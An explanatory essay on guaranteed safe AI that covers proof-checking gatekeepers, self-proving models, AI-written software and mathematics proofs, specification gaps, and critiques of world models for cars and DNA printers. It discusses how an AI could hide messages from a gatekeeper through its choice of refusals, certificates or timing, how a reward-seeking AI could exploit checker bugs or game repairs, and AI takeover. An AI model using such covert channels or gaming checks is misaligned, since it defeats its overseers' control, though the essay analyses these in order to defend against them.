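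Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that a highly intelligent AI could hide something dangerous in a solution that passes every check. Nora Ammann, who directs the UK research programme Safeguarded AI, therefore asks for proof that the AI's answer is correct and that no other answer is. She argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the AI could then convey at most one bit of information, by giving the answer or declining to give it.

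For sorting, a tie-breaking rule makes the answer unique. The specification could require records with the same date to keep their original order. The checker then needs one more line in its second loop to reject any answer where two neighbouring records have the same date but are out of their original order.

But Ammann's limit of one bit applies to each request, so an AI that handles many requests could send a longer message by choosing when to decline. If it declined five requests out of a thousand, its choice of which five could convey about 43 bits. The AI could also encode a message in its choice of certificate, because a theorem usually has many proofs. The gatekeeper should therefore delete the certificate after checking it, or at least keep it away from anyone who might act on a message in it. The time the AI takes to answer could also convey information, unless the gatekeeper releases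 answers on a fixed schedule.

Many useful tasks have more than one correct output. Infinitely many programs sort a list correctly, differing in variable names, instruction order and method. For such cases, Ammann suggests giving up some rigour and limiting how much information the AI's choice of output can contain. The gatekeeper could also remove some of that choice itself, for instance by renaming all the variables or shuffling records that have the same date.

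If a program's specification allows only one output for each input, a message hidden in the code cannot change what the program outputs, but it could still reach another AI that reads the code.

### Models that prove their own answers

*Models that prove their own correctness*, by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum, studies how to train a model to supply its own certificates. It defines a self-proving model as one that, for most inputs of the kind it will meet, gives the right answer and convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The verifier must have at most a tiny probability of accepting a wrong answer, whatever the input and whichever model produced it.

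They tried this on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30, a model might answer 6 and also give the numbers −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

A small transformer learned to answer correctly almost every time, but at first it could not prove its answers were correct. After training on examples of successful proofs, it produced proofs that the verifier accepted for about 60 per cent of inputs. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78 per cent. Training on examples that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation worked best, with proofs accepted for 96 per cent of inputs.

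The verifier catches every wrong answer whether the model succeeds 60 or 96 per cent of the time, so a higher success rate makes the model useful more often but doesn't change the guarantee. Training therefore only has to make the model good on typical inputs, while the verifier protects against errors on unusual ones. But the method needs a verifier that can recognise a correct answer, and none exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

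### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

Until recently, most software was not formally verified because proofs took too much work to write. The operating-system kernel seL4 took about two person-years to build and another twenty to verify. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the seL4 proof is about 200,000 lines long, and CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years.

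In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how much of this work off-the-shelf language models could do. They use the word "vericoding" for writing a program from a formal specification and proving that the program meets it. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
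|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

The models did best in Dafny, where software fills in many routine steps of a proof. Verus has to deal with the limits of machine numbers, such as the overflow that broke binary search. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly in Lean because they were trained mostly on mathematical proofs rather than proofs about code. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, so even the Dafny result is weak evidence about large programs.

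These percentages were already rising fast. On an older benchmark, where models have to restore missing proof hints in existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that this benchmark tests only local repairs, not fixing a bad specification or working within a large body of code. In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that a single model had proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in an existing proof about very simple theoretical computers, with no human help beyond the prompt. Of the model's proofs, 70 per cent were shorter than the originals.

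By October 2026, the work had moved from exercises to software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

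The team avoided writing specifications by using tests that the libraries already had. Many projects test their code by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program enormous numbers of semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. A short test program, the fuzz harness, passes each input to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

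1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors. It adds checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. Software combines this program with a mathematical description of the processor and the Linux operating system, and generates the specification. It requires the program to finish normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
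3. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's small kernel checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library, and the process starts again with a new specification for the repaired program.

Step 4 would let Claude cheat by changing the library so that it does nothing and therefore cannot crash. To guard against this, the team penalised repairs, gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affects, and logged every repair for people to inspect.

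The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. A typical one has about 600,000 lines, for a program of some 18,000 machine instructions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including some that only an input of tens of megabytes could trigger.

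The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look stronger than it is, though, because the seL4 proof covers everything in the kernel's specification. For most of the 123 libraries, the theorem establishes only that a test program doesn't crash, so a library can satisfy it and still return wrong answers. Some test programs check more, for example that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. OpenNET mentions one much stronger result, a proof that the Linux kernel's code for the compression format zlib follows the format's published standard.

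The largest AI-written proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that translating it into a form a computer could check would take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. An Anthropic researcher occasionally told them what to work on next.

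Claude's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the resulting code is not in a form suitable for Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. This makes the code harder to reuse but does not affect whether the theorem is proved.

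This is close to an ideal case for a gatekeeper. Lean checked the entire proof, and another program confirmed that the theorem it proved was the same as Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who wants to know what Claude proved can read that short statement and the definitions it uses, and ignore the 13 million lines. Everyone had agreed on what the theorem meant long before anyone could prove it, but few pieces of software have a specification whose meaning is so widely agreed on.

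### How verified software still fails

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington looked for bugs in three distributed systems, programs that run on several machines and have to keep their data consistent. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or give clients wrong results.

None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to things outside it, such as the network and the disk. This code didn't work the way the proofs assumed. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In one of the tools, a crash of the underlying prover could be mistaken for a successful proof.

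In the same year, a famous failure affected nearly every modern Wi-Fi device. Researchers had formally proved the security of the exchange in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found that an attacker could trick the device into installing the same key twice. This resets a counter whose values must never repeat, which can expose the encrypted data. The theorem that the key stayed secret was still true, but nobody had thought to specify that a device should install the key only once.

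Verification nevertheless removed most of the bugs it targeted. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study in which they tested C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Even after six years of processor time, they found bugs in CompCert only in the parts without proofs. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of her programme's aims, that the US defence research agency DARPA put seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles, including a helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by security experts.

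The gap between the theorem and the intended guarantee could be harder to notice in AI-written proofs, because nobody learns the details by spending years on the proof. Lim and colleagues show how this could happen with a small library they wrote for the purpose. A program opens a stream of data, reads it in pieces and closes it. Before each read, the library should limit the request to the amount of data remaining, but it mistakenly uses the total length of the stream.

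Suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream, then tries to read another 40. Only 24 remain, so the library also copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream, which could be someone's password. One can still prove that the library's fuzz harness never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes, because the harness reads only once before closing the stream. People who saw that the library was "verified" might reasonably think it was safe to read from it twice.

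Lim and colleagues propose replacing such harnesses with ones that can turn their input into any permitted sequence of calls. For instance, a program may read from a stream any number of times, but not after closing it. A proof about that harness would cover every program that follows the library's rules. They have released harnesses of this type for 29 libraries, but left the proofs as a challenge for others. These proofs will be harder because they have to cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and all the state the library keeps between calls.

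Bugs in the tools may also matter more when the proofs come from an AI. Fonseca and colleagues had to look for these bugs, and an ordinary programmer might use a tool for years without running into one. An AI that gets a reward for every accepted proof may try millions of variations and stumble on a flaw in the checker, or exploit one deliberately. This is a good reason to keep the checker tiny and to repeat the check with a second, independently written one.

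### Stating what people want

As proofs become easier to produce, most of what people have to trust is in the specification. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research calls writing it "intent formalization", and his 2026 paper of that name presents it as a grand challenge for reliable coding with AI agents. Ammann likewise writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and her programme funds some tools that help people examine them.

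Companies that sell verification have reached the same view, although they also have a commercial interest in it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude formalised part of Anthropic's own software and found enough bugs for 16 sets of repairs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it did not show that the software was correct, because Claude had also chosen the model of the software and the properties to prove.

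The DNA company's screening program shows the difficulty. Suppose the manager asks for software that rejects any order containing a listed fragment. A program that rejects every order meets this specification, so she adds that it must accept all the others. The specification now gives one right answer for each order, but it overlooks DNA's second strand. Each strand determines the other, so if the listed fragment is AAGC, its partner strand reads GCTT. A customer who orders GCTT as double-stranded DNA therefore receives the listed fragment as well. The program would accept that order, and the proof that it meets the specification would still be valid.

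No proof checker can detect this mistake, because nothing it receives contains the necessary information. A biologist would notice it quickly if she saw the right example. Software can help by searching for orders for which two plausible specifications give different results, and then asking the biologist whether the company should print them. It can also test a specification by trying to satisfy it with deliberately useless programs, such as one that returns an empty list. Ammann suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a specification in this way.

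But if the same AI writes the program and chooses the examples, it may miss the same problem twice, or conceal it. Two people or systems could write specifications independently and then try to prove them equivalent. That would catch many mistakes, but not those made because neither of them knew some fact about DNA.

Mistakes of this kind were common in the vericoding tests. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of the solutions that had passed the checker. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations of the original task. In these cases the proof was valid but established something other than what the task's author had wanted. The models wrote trivial programs when a specification was weak enough to allow them.

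Some properties need little or no intent formalisation, because nearly everyone wants them from nearly every program. For example, no program should read memory that doesn't belong to it. This partly explains how Anthropic could cover 123 libraries so fast, and it makes such properties a sensible place to start. Proving these properties could be very valuable for security, since attackers often get in through memory errors. But proving them for a library does nothing to ensure that the library's main job has been described correctly.

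For other outputs, writing a specification seems infeasible. Ammann does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is so open-ended. She expects it to work better for managing power grids, supply chains and similar systems that science already describes well. For these systems, the proof also has to cover effects outside the computer.

### When a tool becomes an agent

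Some researchers hope that verified outputs could remove the need for AI agents that act on their own. People would use AI as a tool that answers well-defined questions and supplies proofs, and they would decide what to do with the answers. Hatfield-Dodds, whose doubts about verifying neural networks came up earlier, broadly favours using AI to write verified software. But he thinks this cannot replace work on the safety of general AI, partly because people can so easily turn a tool into an agent.

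A user only has to ask the tool which action would be best, request the answer as commands for a robot, and send those commands to the robot automatically:

```
repeat:
    observation = what the robot's sensors report
    commands = the tool's advice on what to do next, given the observation
    send the commands to the robot
```

A tool combined with a loop pursues a goal without anyone approving its actions, even though the tool itself has not changed. Hatfield-Dodds says that "a trivial for-loop is the only difference between a tool and an agent". If he is right, a company that releases only a tool has in effect released an agent, because some customer will write the loop.

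In his reply to the talk, Omohundro did not dispute that people can turn tools into agents, and said his own work was about this problem. He argued that AI doesn't need its own goals to be useful, because a system that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved. To deal with the loop, he proposed putting gatekeepers between AI systems and whatever they can act on. If the robot accepts only commands with a proof that it will stay below a certain speed near people, it doesn't matter whether the commands come from a person, a tool or a loop.

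This is a good answer for devices that have such a gatekeeper. Each command has to pass the check however long the loop runs, although a series of individually acceptable commands may together do something nobody would have approved. The answer is much weaker for the internet. Email accounts, online shops and social networks accept almost anything a person could type, and no one has a specification that separates harmful messages from harmless ones.

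Omohundro also admitted that powerful AI may be hard to confine. If it needed trillion-dollar data centres, governments could regulate those and require gatekeepers. But he pointed to research from early 2025 in which small models became good at mathematics, and concluded that even a model on a phone might become capable of harm. Someone who runs such a model at home can leave the gatekeeper out. He therefore wants to secure the infrastructure that an AI could attack, which requires the infrastructure's owners to adopt gatekeepers even if the AI's users do not.

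So far there is little sign of a general agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. Ammann's programme originally aimed to build that consensus, but in May 2026 she wrote that timely international agreement on it had become less likely and that the programme would focus on making society more resilient instead.

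## Whether proofs can reach the physical and social world

A gatekeeper needs a description of what a command would do before it can decide whether an AI may send that command to a power station or a DNA printer. Critics doubt that anyone can write such a description for the dangers that matter most. Defenders reply that the description may be vague, as long as it covers everything that could happen. Their case is good for machines with well-understood physics, but much weaker for the human body and for people's reactions to what an AI tells them. Recent progress in writing proofs has done little to strengthen it in those two areas.

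### What a guarantee about effects needs

Suppose a hospital lets an AI set the rate of a drug pump. An output of "five millilitres an hour" may be valid and still harm the patient, depending on the drug, her weight and how well her kidneys work. A guarantee that it won't harm her needs the framework's world model, which lists what could happen after each output, and its specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. The proof shows that every outcome on the list is acceptable. The patient is safe if the list includes what actually happens, but only pharmacology can establish that it does.

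Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the system | A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that generates video of the road after each possible manoeuvre |
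| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models people have made | An AI that proposes epidemic models and also takes the published ones seriously |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | An epidemic model after epidemiologists have checked every equation |
| 4 | A model formally verified as a sound abstraction of physical laws | Limits on a car's stopping distance, derived from mechanics |
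| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | A program that never approves a listed DNA sequence, whoever orders it |

Level 5 can be easier to reach than level 3 if the property concerns only the system itself. One system can also mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous model of the people around it.

At level 4, a model is a "sound abstraction" if, for any real state, its possible next steps include whatever physics produces a moment later, described in the model's coarser terms. Computer engineers use such an abstraction when they treat voltages as zeros and ones, but even this one can fail. Repeatedly reading the same memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells, which is impossible in the digital model, and attackers have used this effect to break into computers. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers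 have hacked formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware.

They argue that current physics is completely accurate in the conditions that matter here, and that the main obstacle to level 4 is the immense computation it requires. But engineers rarely derive their models from fundamental physics. They measure how rubber or steel behaves and fit a model to the results, so many of the assumptions in a practical proof would come from experiments.

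The specifications have their own scale.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A system released without any stated limits |
| 1 | The verdict of a pool of human judges | People rate a sample of a chatbot's replies |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A language model applies the rule "do not help anyone make a weapon" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The printer never makes a listed sequence |
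| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | A robot arm never touches anything a network classifies as a person |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | Dosage rules for 1,000 drugs, which pharmacists read one by one |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harming a patient |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | None exists |

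"Harm" is difficult to define even for a single patient. In a 2026 programme statement, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. An operation with a 2 per cent risk of death could then be acceptable for a patient who has a 5 per cent risk without it. But the world model has to predict what would happen both with and without the AI's action, and "doing nothing" has no clear meaning for the controller of a moving car.

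People can instead specify something easier to measure that usually accompanies safety. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such proxies can fail once a system optimises for them. Building codes, for example, work partly because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stay up. A saboteur could search for a design that satisfies every rule and still collapses, and a proof that the design follows the code would not reveal the sabotage.

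### Dickson's objections

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of these plans, arguing from what verification had achieved in engineering so far.

His first objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to make sure that bugs in the landing software would not cause a failure. They had not proved that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

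Self-driving cars are an even better test, because they rely heavily on AI, lives are at stake and companies have spent huge sums on them. Their developers use formal verification for parts of the onboard system, but nobody sells a car with a proof that it won't crash. Dickson argues that such proofs would be so valuable that someone would already have produced them if they were remotely practical.

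His second objection is that the gravest threats are too complex to model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person requires a physical simulation of the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A chatbot's reply could be even harder to model, because the user might post it online, put it in a political speech or send it to a stranger, and nobody can know in advance whose mind the model has to include. A reply can also mislead people without containing anything false.

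Third, even a perfect model needs initial measurements, which Dickson considers unobtainable for most serious threats. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about one-millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Finally, he expected help from AI to come too late. He accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but saw little sign that it would soon supply the models and measurements. Experts had spent millions of hours on these, and AI at the level of a human expert would only add more experts. A superintelligence might succeed, but by then people would be facing the danger.

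Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the framework's world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and examining why it would or wouldn't.

### A vague model can still be sound

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers these objections. She agrees that every guarantee is about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly, but argues that a model can be imprecise without being wrong. For example, a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 degrees or 49. She wants a sound overapproximation, a model that includes everything the world might do and probably much that it won't.

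Suppose a tank of liquid is now between 30 and 32 degrees, and engineers know that nothing in the plant can change its temperature by more than 3 degrees a minute. After five minutes it must be between 15 and 47 degrees, which proves that it has stayed below 50. After six minutes the upper limit is 50, so the engineers can no longer prove this, even if the real temperature hasn't changed. The model needs no information about currents in the liquid or what the operators are doing. But its guarantees depend on the 3-degree limit being correct, and the range of possible temperatures widens with time.

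The same approach can deal with human behaviour. A probabilistic model might include a rate at which a driver brakes suddenly, such as once in 10,000 kilometres, and that rate could be wrong. A nondeterministic model includes everything the driver might do, without assigning probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check that the specification holds for every one of these behaviours, which avoids the need for an accurate theory of drivers.

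A sound model also doesn't need complete measurements. If a weight bounces on a spring without friction, its total energy never changes. The energy in the spring is kx²/2, where k is the stiffness of the spring and x is how far it has stretched. So if the starting energy is at most E, the weight can never be further than √(2E/k) from its resting position. For 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the limit is 10 centimetres. Nobody has to know where the weight started or how fast it was moving. Where such a limit exists, it is a good answer to Dickson's third objection, but nobody knows a comparable limit for a brain.

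Ammann also points out that a model can leave out most of the physics. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modeled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs, and the robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people. Nobody has proved a limit on the error from this simplification. She suggests that a runtime monitor could detect when the real ball departs from the predictions and then switch to a more cautious controller.

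These arguments show that a model can be sound without being precise, but it is harder to settle whether it can also be useful. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that researchers could avoid this problem in the cases that matter. He likes runtime monitors but thinks they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems too strong, since a proof that depends on dry brakes is more useful if a monitor checks that they are dry.

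Another commenter there asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Someone suggested assuming that no message shorter than some number of bits can manipulate a person, then limiting users to that many one-bit answers, but admitted that nobody knows a safe number. An ordinary paragraph of English carries several hundred bits, so the limit might rule out most conversation.

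Ammann favours domains that science already describes well, and says chaotic effects must not dominate them. The approach suits problems that depend on individual people only if their differences average out. For example, a million households might each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a typical variation of 1 kilowatt. If they vary independently, their total typically varies by only 1,000 kilowatts, or 0.1 per cent. The differences no longer average out when they all put the kettle on at half-time of a televised match, so engineers also need to know which events affect everyone at once.

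Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates of guaranteed safe AI point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that it can work, but explain why it matters by appealing to the need for rigorous guarantees for AI in general. He acknowledges that these are often different people, but a power grid and a persuasive chatbot need very different models.

Defenders also reply that every method of making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world, and that building a formal model at least requires people to write them down. They are right, and written assumptions give outsiders something definite to dispute, provided the outsiders can understand them. The threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers also makes assumptions explicit, often in a few pages that a non-mathematician can read. A formal model is worth the extra work when people need to know exactly what follows from the assumptions, as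 they do for a car's stopping distance.

### A car that never causes a crash

The best worked example of this approach comes from driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When one car follows another, the rule allows for the worst the driver in front can do, which is to brake as hard as possible. It also allows for a delay before the car behind responds, during which that car might even be speeding up. The required gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs:

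```
gap = v·t + a·t²/2 + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)
```

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car can reliably brake at rate b, and the front car cannot brake harder than rate B.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the response time is 1 second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car needs 159 metres to stop and the front car 56, so the gap must be at least 103 metres. The formula contains no prediction about whether the driver in front will brake. But a driver who follows the common advice to stay two seconds behind would leave only 60 metres, so other cars would keep moving into the larger gap that these cautious values require.

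In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, David Manheim explains how to build a car around such rules. A neural network does the driving, and a simple verified program blocks any manoeuvre that would break the rules. The program runs on a verified operating-system kernel, and ordinary engineering analysis supplies the failure rates of the sensors. Given its assumptions, the proof would show that the car does not cause crashes, though somebody else could still hit it.

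A critic in the comments objected that roads can be slippery, that the system can misread the layout of a road, and that pedestrians don't follow the rules. Under the formula, if ice halves both cars' braking, the required gap grows from 103 to about 175 metres, so a car that still assumes a dry road follows too closely. Manheim replied that engineers already analyse such risks, but he also added several conditions to his claim, including that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid them.

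What a proof of a car's safety covers depends on what it assumes about pedestrians. For a car never to hit anyone, whatever people do, it would have to be able to stop before every point that anyone nearby could reach in time. On a street with narrow pavements, it would have to crawl past everybody. If the rules assume that pedestrians behave reasonably, the car can drive at a normal speed, but the proof no longer covers a toddler who runs into the road. Courts and insurers already judge human drivers in much this way, so the standard is reasonable for deciding who is to blame, but estimating how many children the cars will hit still requires accident statistics.

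The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied to Manheim that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A system that has data on many wet roads can estimate how much stopping distances vary on them, and he considers that problem solved. The other kind concerns things the system has never encountered, such as a kangaroo or a new type of scooter. To act cautiously, the system has to detect that they are new, which it can do only if its network represents them differently from familiar things. Dietterich thinks nobody can guarantee that. Georgetown University's CSET likewise describes getting learned systems to "know what they don't know" as an open research problem.

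This also limits the runtime monitors that Ammann relies on. A monitor can compare a car's measured braking with the value in the proof. But if the vision network has labelled a kangaroo as a bush, the monitor may detect nothing unusual until the kangaroo jumps.

Manheim agreed with Dietterich's general point about open worlds, but disagreed that it undermines the narrower claim about causing crashes. Dietterich then proposed the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. Manheim changed his title accordingly.

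Dietterich's later slides, *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (2025), treat safety as continual control and redesign. Operators look for anomalies, near misses and conditions the system wasn't designed for, and then change the design. In his earlier exchange with Manheim, Dietterich said that the biggest threat to such work is often a budget cut or the departure of experienced staff. A proof about a car may therefore depend on its maintenance department continuing to operate for the next ten years.

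### What to prove about a DNA printer

Arguments about provably safe DNA synthesis often go wrong because people have different specifications in mind.

| What to prove | What the proof needs | Useful sequences it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| The printer never makes a listed sequence | A list, a matching program and a machine that prints only what the program approves | Few, mainly for researchers who study the listed pathogens |
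| The sequence cannot produce a virus that enters human cells | A sound model of how viral proteins interact with the surface of a cell | Some gene therapies, and perhaps many other medicines |
| The sequence can do no harm | A model of everything anyone might do with it and of all the consequences | Almost all of them |

Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each genetic sequence is safe for humans. He said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro replied that they had meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences and the printer would refuse everything else.

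His version needs hardly any biology in the proof, because the board judges the sequences. But there are about 4 × 10^180 possible sequences of 300 DNA letters, so a list of permitted sequences would block nearly every new design until the board approved it. A list of forbidden sequences would let new designs through, including dangerous ones that nobody has thought of.

The framework paper by Dalrymple and colleagues includes an easy and a hard version of the task. It lists synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the "low-hanging fruit". In its much more ambitious worked example, the system must reject any sequence that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and the world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. Dickson's objections have force mainly against this harder version.

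Ammann proposes a task of intermediate difficulty, which is to show that a virus cannot infect people. Predicting how often someone will cough might indeed require an impossible simulation, but she argues that for this task it is enough to model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each model would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If the virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000, there would be 90,000 small problems to solve instead of one simulation of 36 trillion cells.

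This reduction is clever, but its soundness depends on biology that the proof has to assume. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check limited to proteins would be incomplete. The model of each pair must also never miss a real interaction, and current methods for predicting how proteins bind are useful but don't guarantee this. Some sequences could also do harm without any virus. They might code for a toxin, or, in Dickson's example, someone might insert them directly into human cells by gene editing.

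Ammann concedes that the check would reject some helpful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells. Screening only for the ability to bind to human cells would also flag many useful drugs. She would therefore build a collection of antibodies against the proteins the screening flags. The company would refuse to print a flagged fragment only if nobody could find an antibody that neutralises it. She acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities.

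Manheim would also accept many false alarms in return for very few misses. If a company receives 100,000 orders a year and the check wrongly flags 5 per cent, people have to review about 5,000 of them. That may be tolerable if the reviewers can tell which ones are safe. If they can't, the company has to either refuse the flagged orders or approve them without a guarantee.

The third specification cannot work if taken literally, because a verifier would have to reject the gene used to make insulin, which keeps millions of people alive but can kill in an overdose. Limiting the probability of harm is more sensible, as Ammann points out in response to Dickson's complaint that advocates promise certainty. But a limit of 1 per cent per order would permit up to 1,000 dangerous products among 100,000 orders. A limit of one in a billion would be reassuring, but it would require similar confidence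 in the biological model, which tests could not easily provide.

### Harmless requests and an old database

A commenter on Dickson's critique explained why "harms nothing anywhere" is hard to specify even for software. Proving that a program does what its owner wants is laborious but possible. It is harder to prove that the program will never send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger a bug, possibly undiscovered, in an outdated database server somewhere on the internet.

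A server might crash when someone deletes a record, searches for it and then sorts the results, even though each request is harmless on its own and the manual allows all three. To rule out this sequence, the specification would have to mention it, or the world model would have to contain the server's code, including the bug. Since the program could reach millions of other systems, the model would need the code of all of them. Blocking all requests would prevent such crashes, but it would also make the program useless.

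This example involves only computers, whose code someone could in principle inspect. A DNA sequence interacts with cells, which have no such code. A persuasive message may interact with a reader's memories, friends and mood.

For the database, it is better to verify the server than the program that contacts it. If the server provably handles every possible series of requests, its owner doesn't have to know who sends them or why, even if the sender is a superintelligent AI looking for a weakness. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries are a step in this direction, although most don't cover long series of calls.

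This changes the task from proving that an AI is harmless to proving that particular things can withstand it. Omohundro's work now has the same emphasis. This approach suits servers, locks and cryptographic hardware because engineers can redesign them until a proof succeeds, which they can't do with the human immune system or a voter.

### What cheaper proofs have changed

Dickson's argument from the lack of examples has become weaker for software. Few verified systems existed in 2024, partly because proofs took so much work to write. The proof for seL4 took twenty person-years. AI has since greatly reduced that work, so Dickson's expectation that near-term results would look much like existing ones was too pessimistic about code. It has held up better for physical systems, where the missing part is usually a model of the system rather than the proof.

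Faster proof-writing doesn't answer his first objection, because the proof is still only about a model. But it makes bigger and more cautious models practical, since software can now work through far more cases. That helps with his second and third objections when a sound model exists but the proof would once have been too long. Someone still has to measure in a laboratory how a new protein binds to a cell.

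Ammann's own programme reflects this difference. In May 2026, Ammann still listed among its research questions which systems and behaviours people can model formally. The programme aims to create a common language for models that combine software, physical processes and several kinds of uncertainty. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where it has invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or test them by attacking them.

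Dickson's fourth objection is partly out of date, because AI became very good at proofs before anyone built a superintelligence. But he had expected progress on proofs, and mainly doubted that AI would help model the world. Ammann thinks it can help with that too, by drafting parts of a model and searching the scientific literature. She does not want AI to do all the modelling, because its mistakes or deceptions would then become part of the guarantee. Experts would have to check the result, and AI can draft a model of an epidemic much faster than epidemiologists can read it.

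Dalrymple and colleagues give another reason to expect that good enough models are possible. They argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to take over the world would have to predict the world reliably, so accurate models must exist by the time such an AI does. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of one successful plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. The AI's model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. And if the first adequate model of society arrives together with an AI capable of taking over society, the model arrives too late to help, as Dickson points out.

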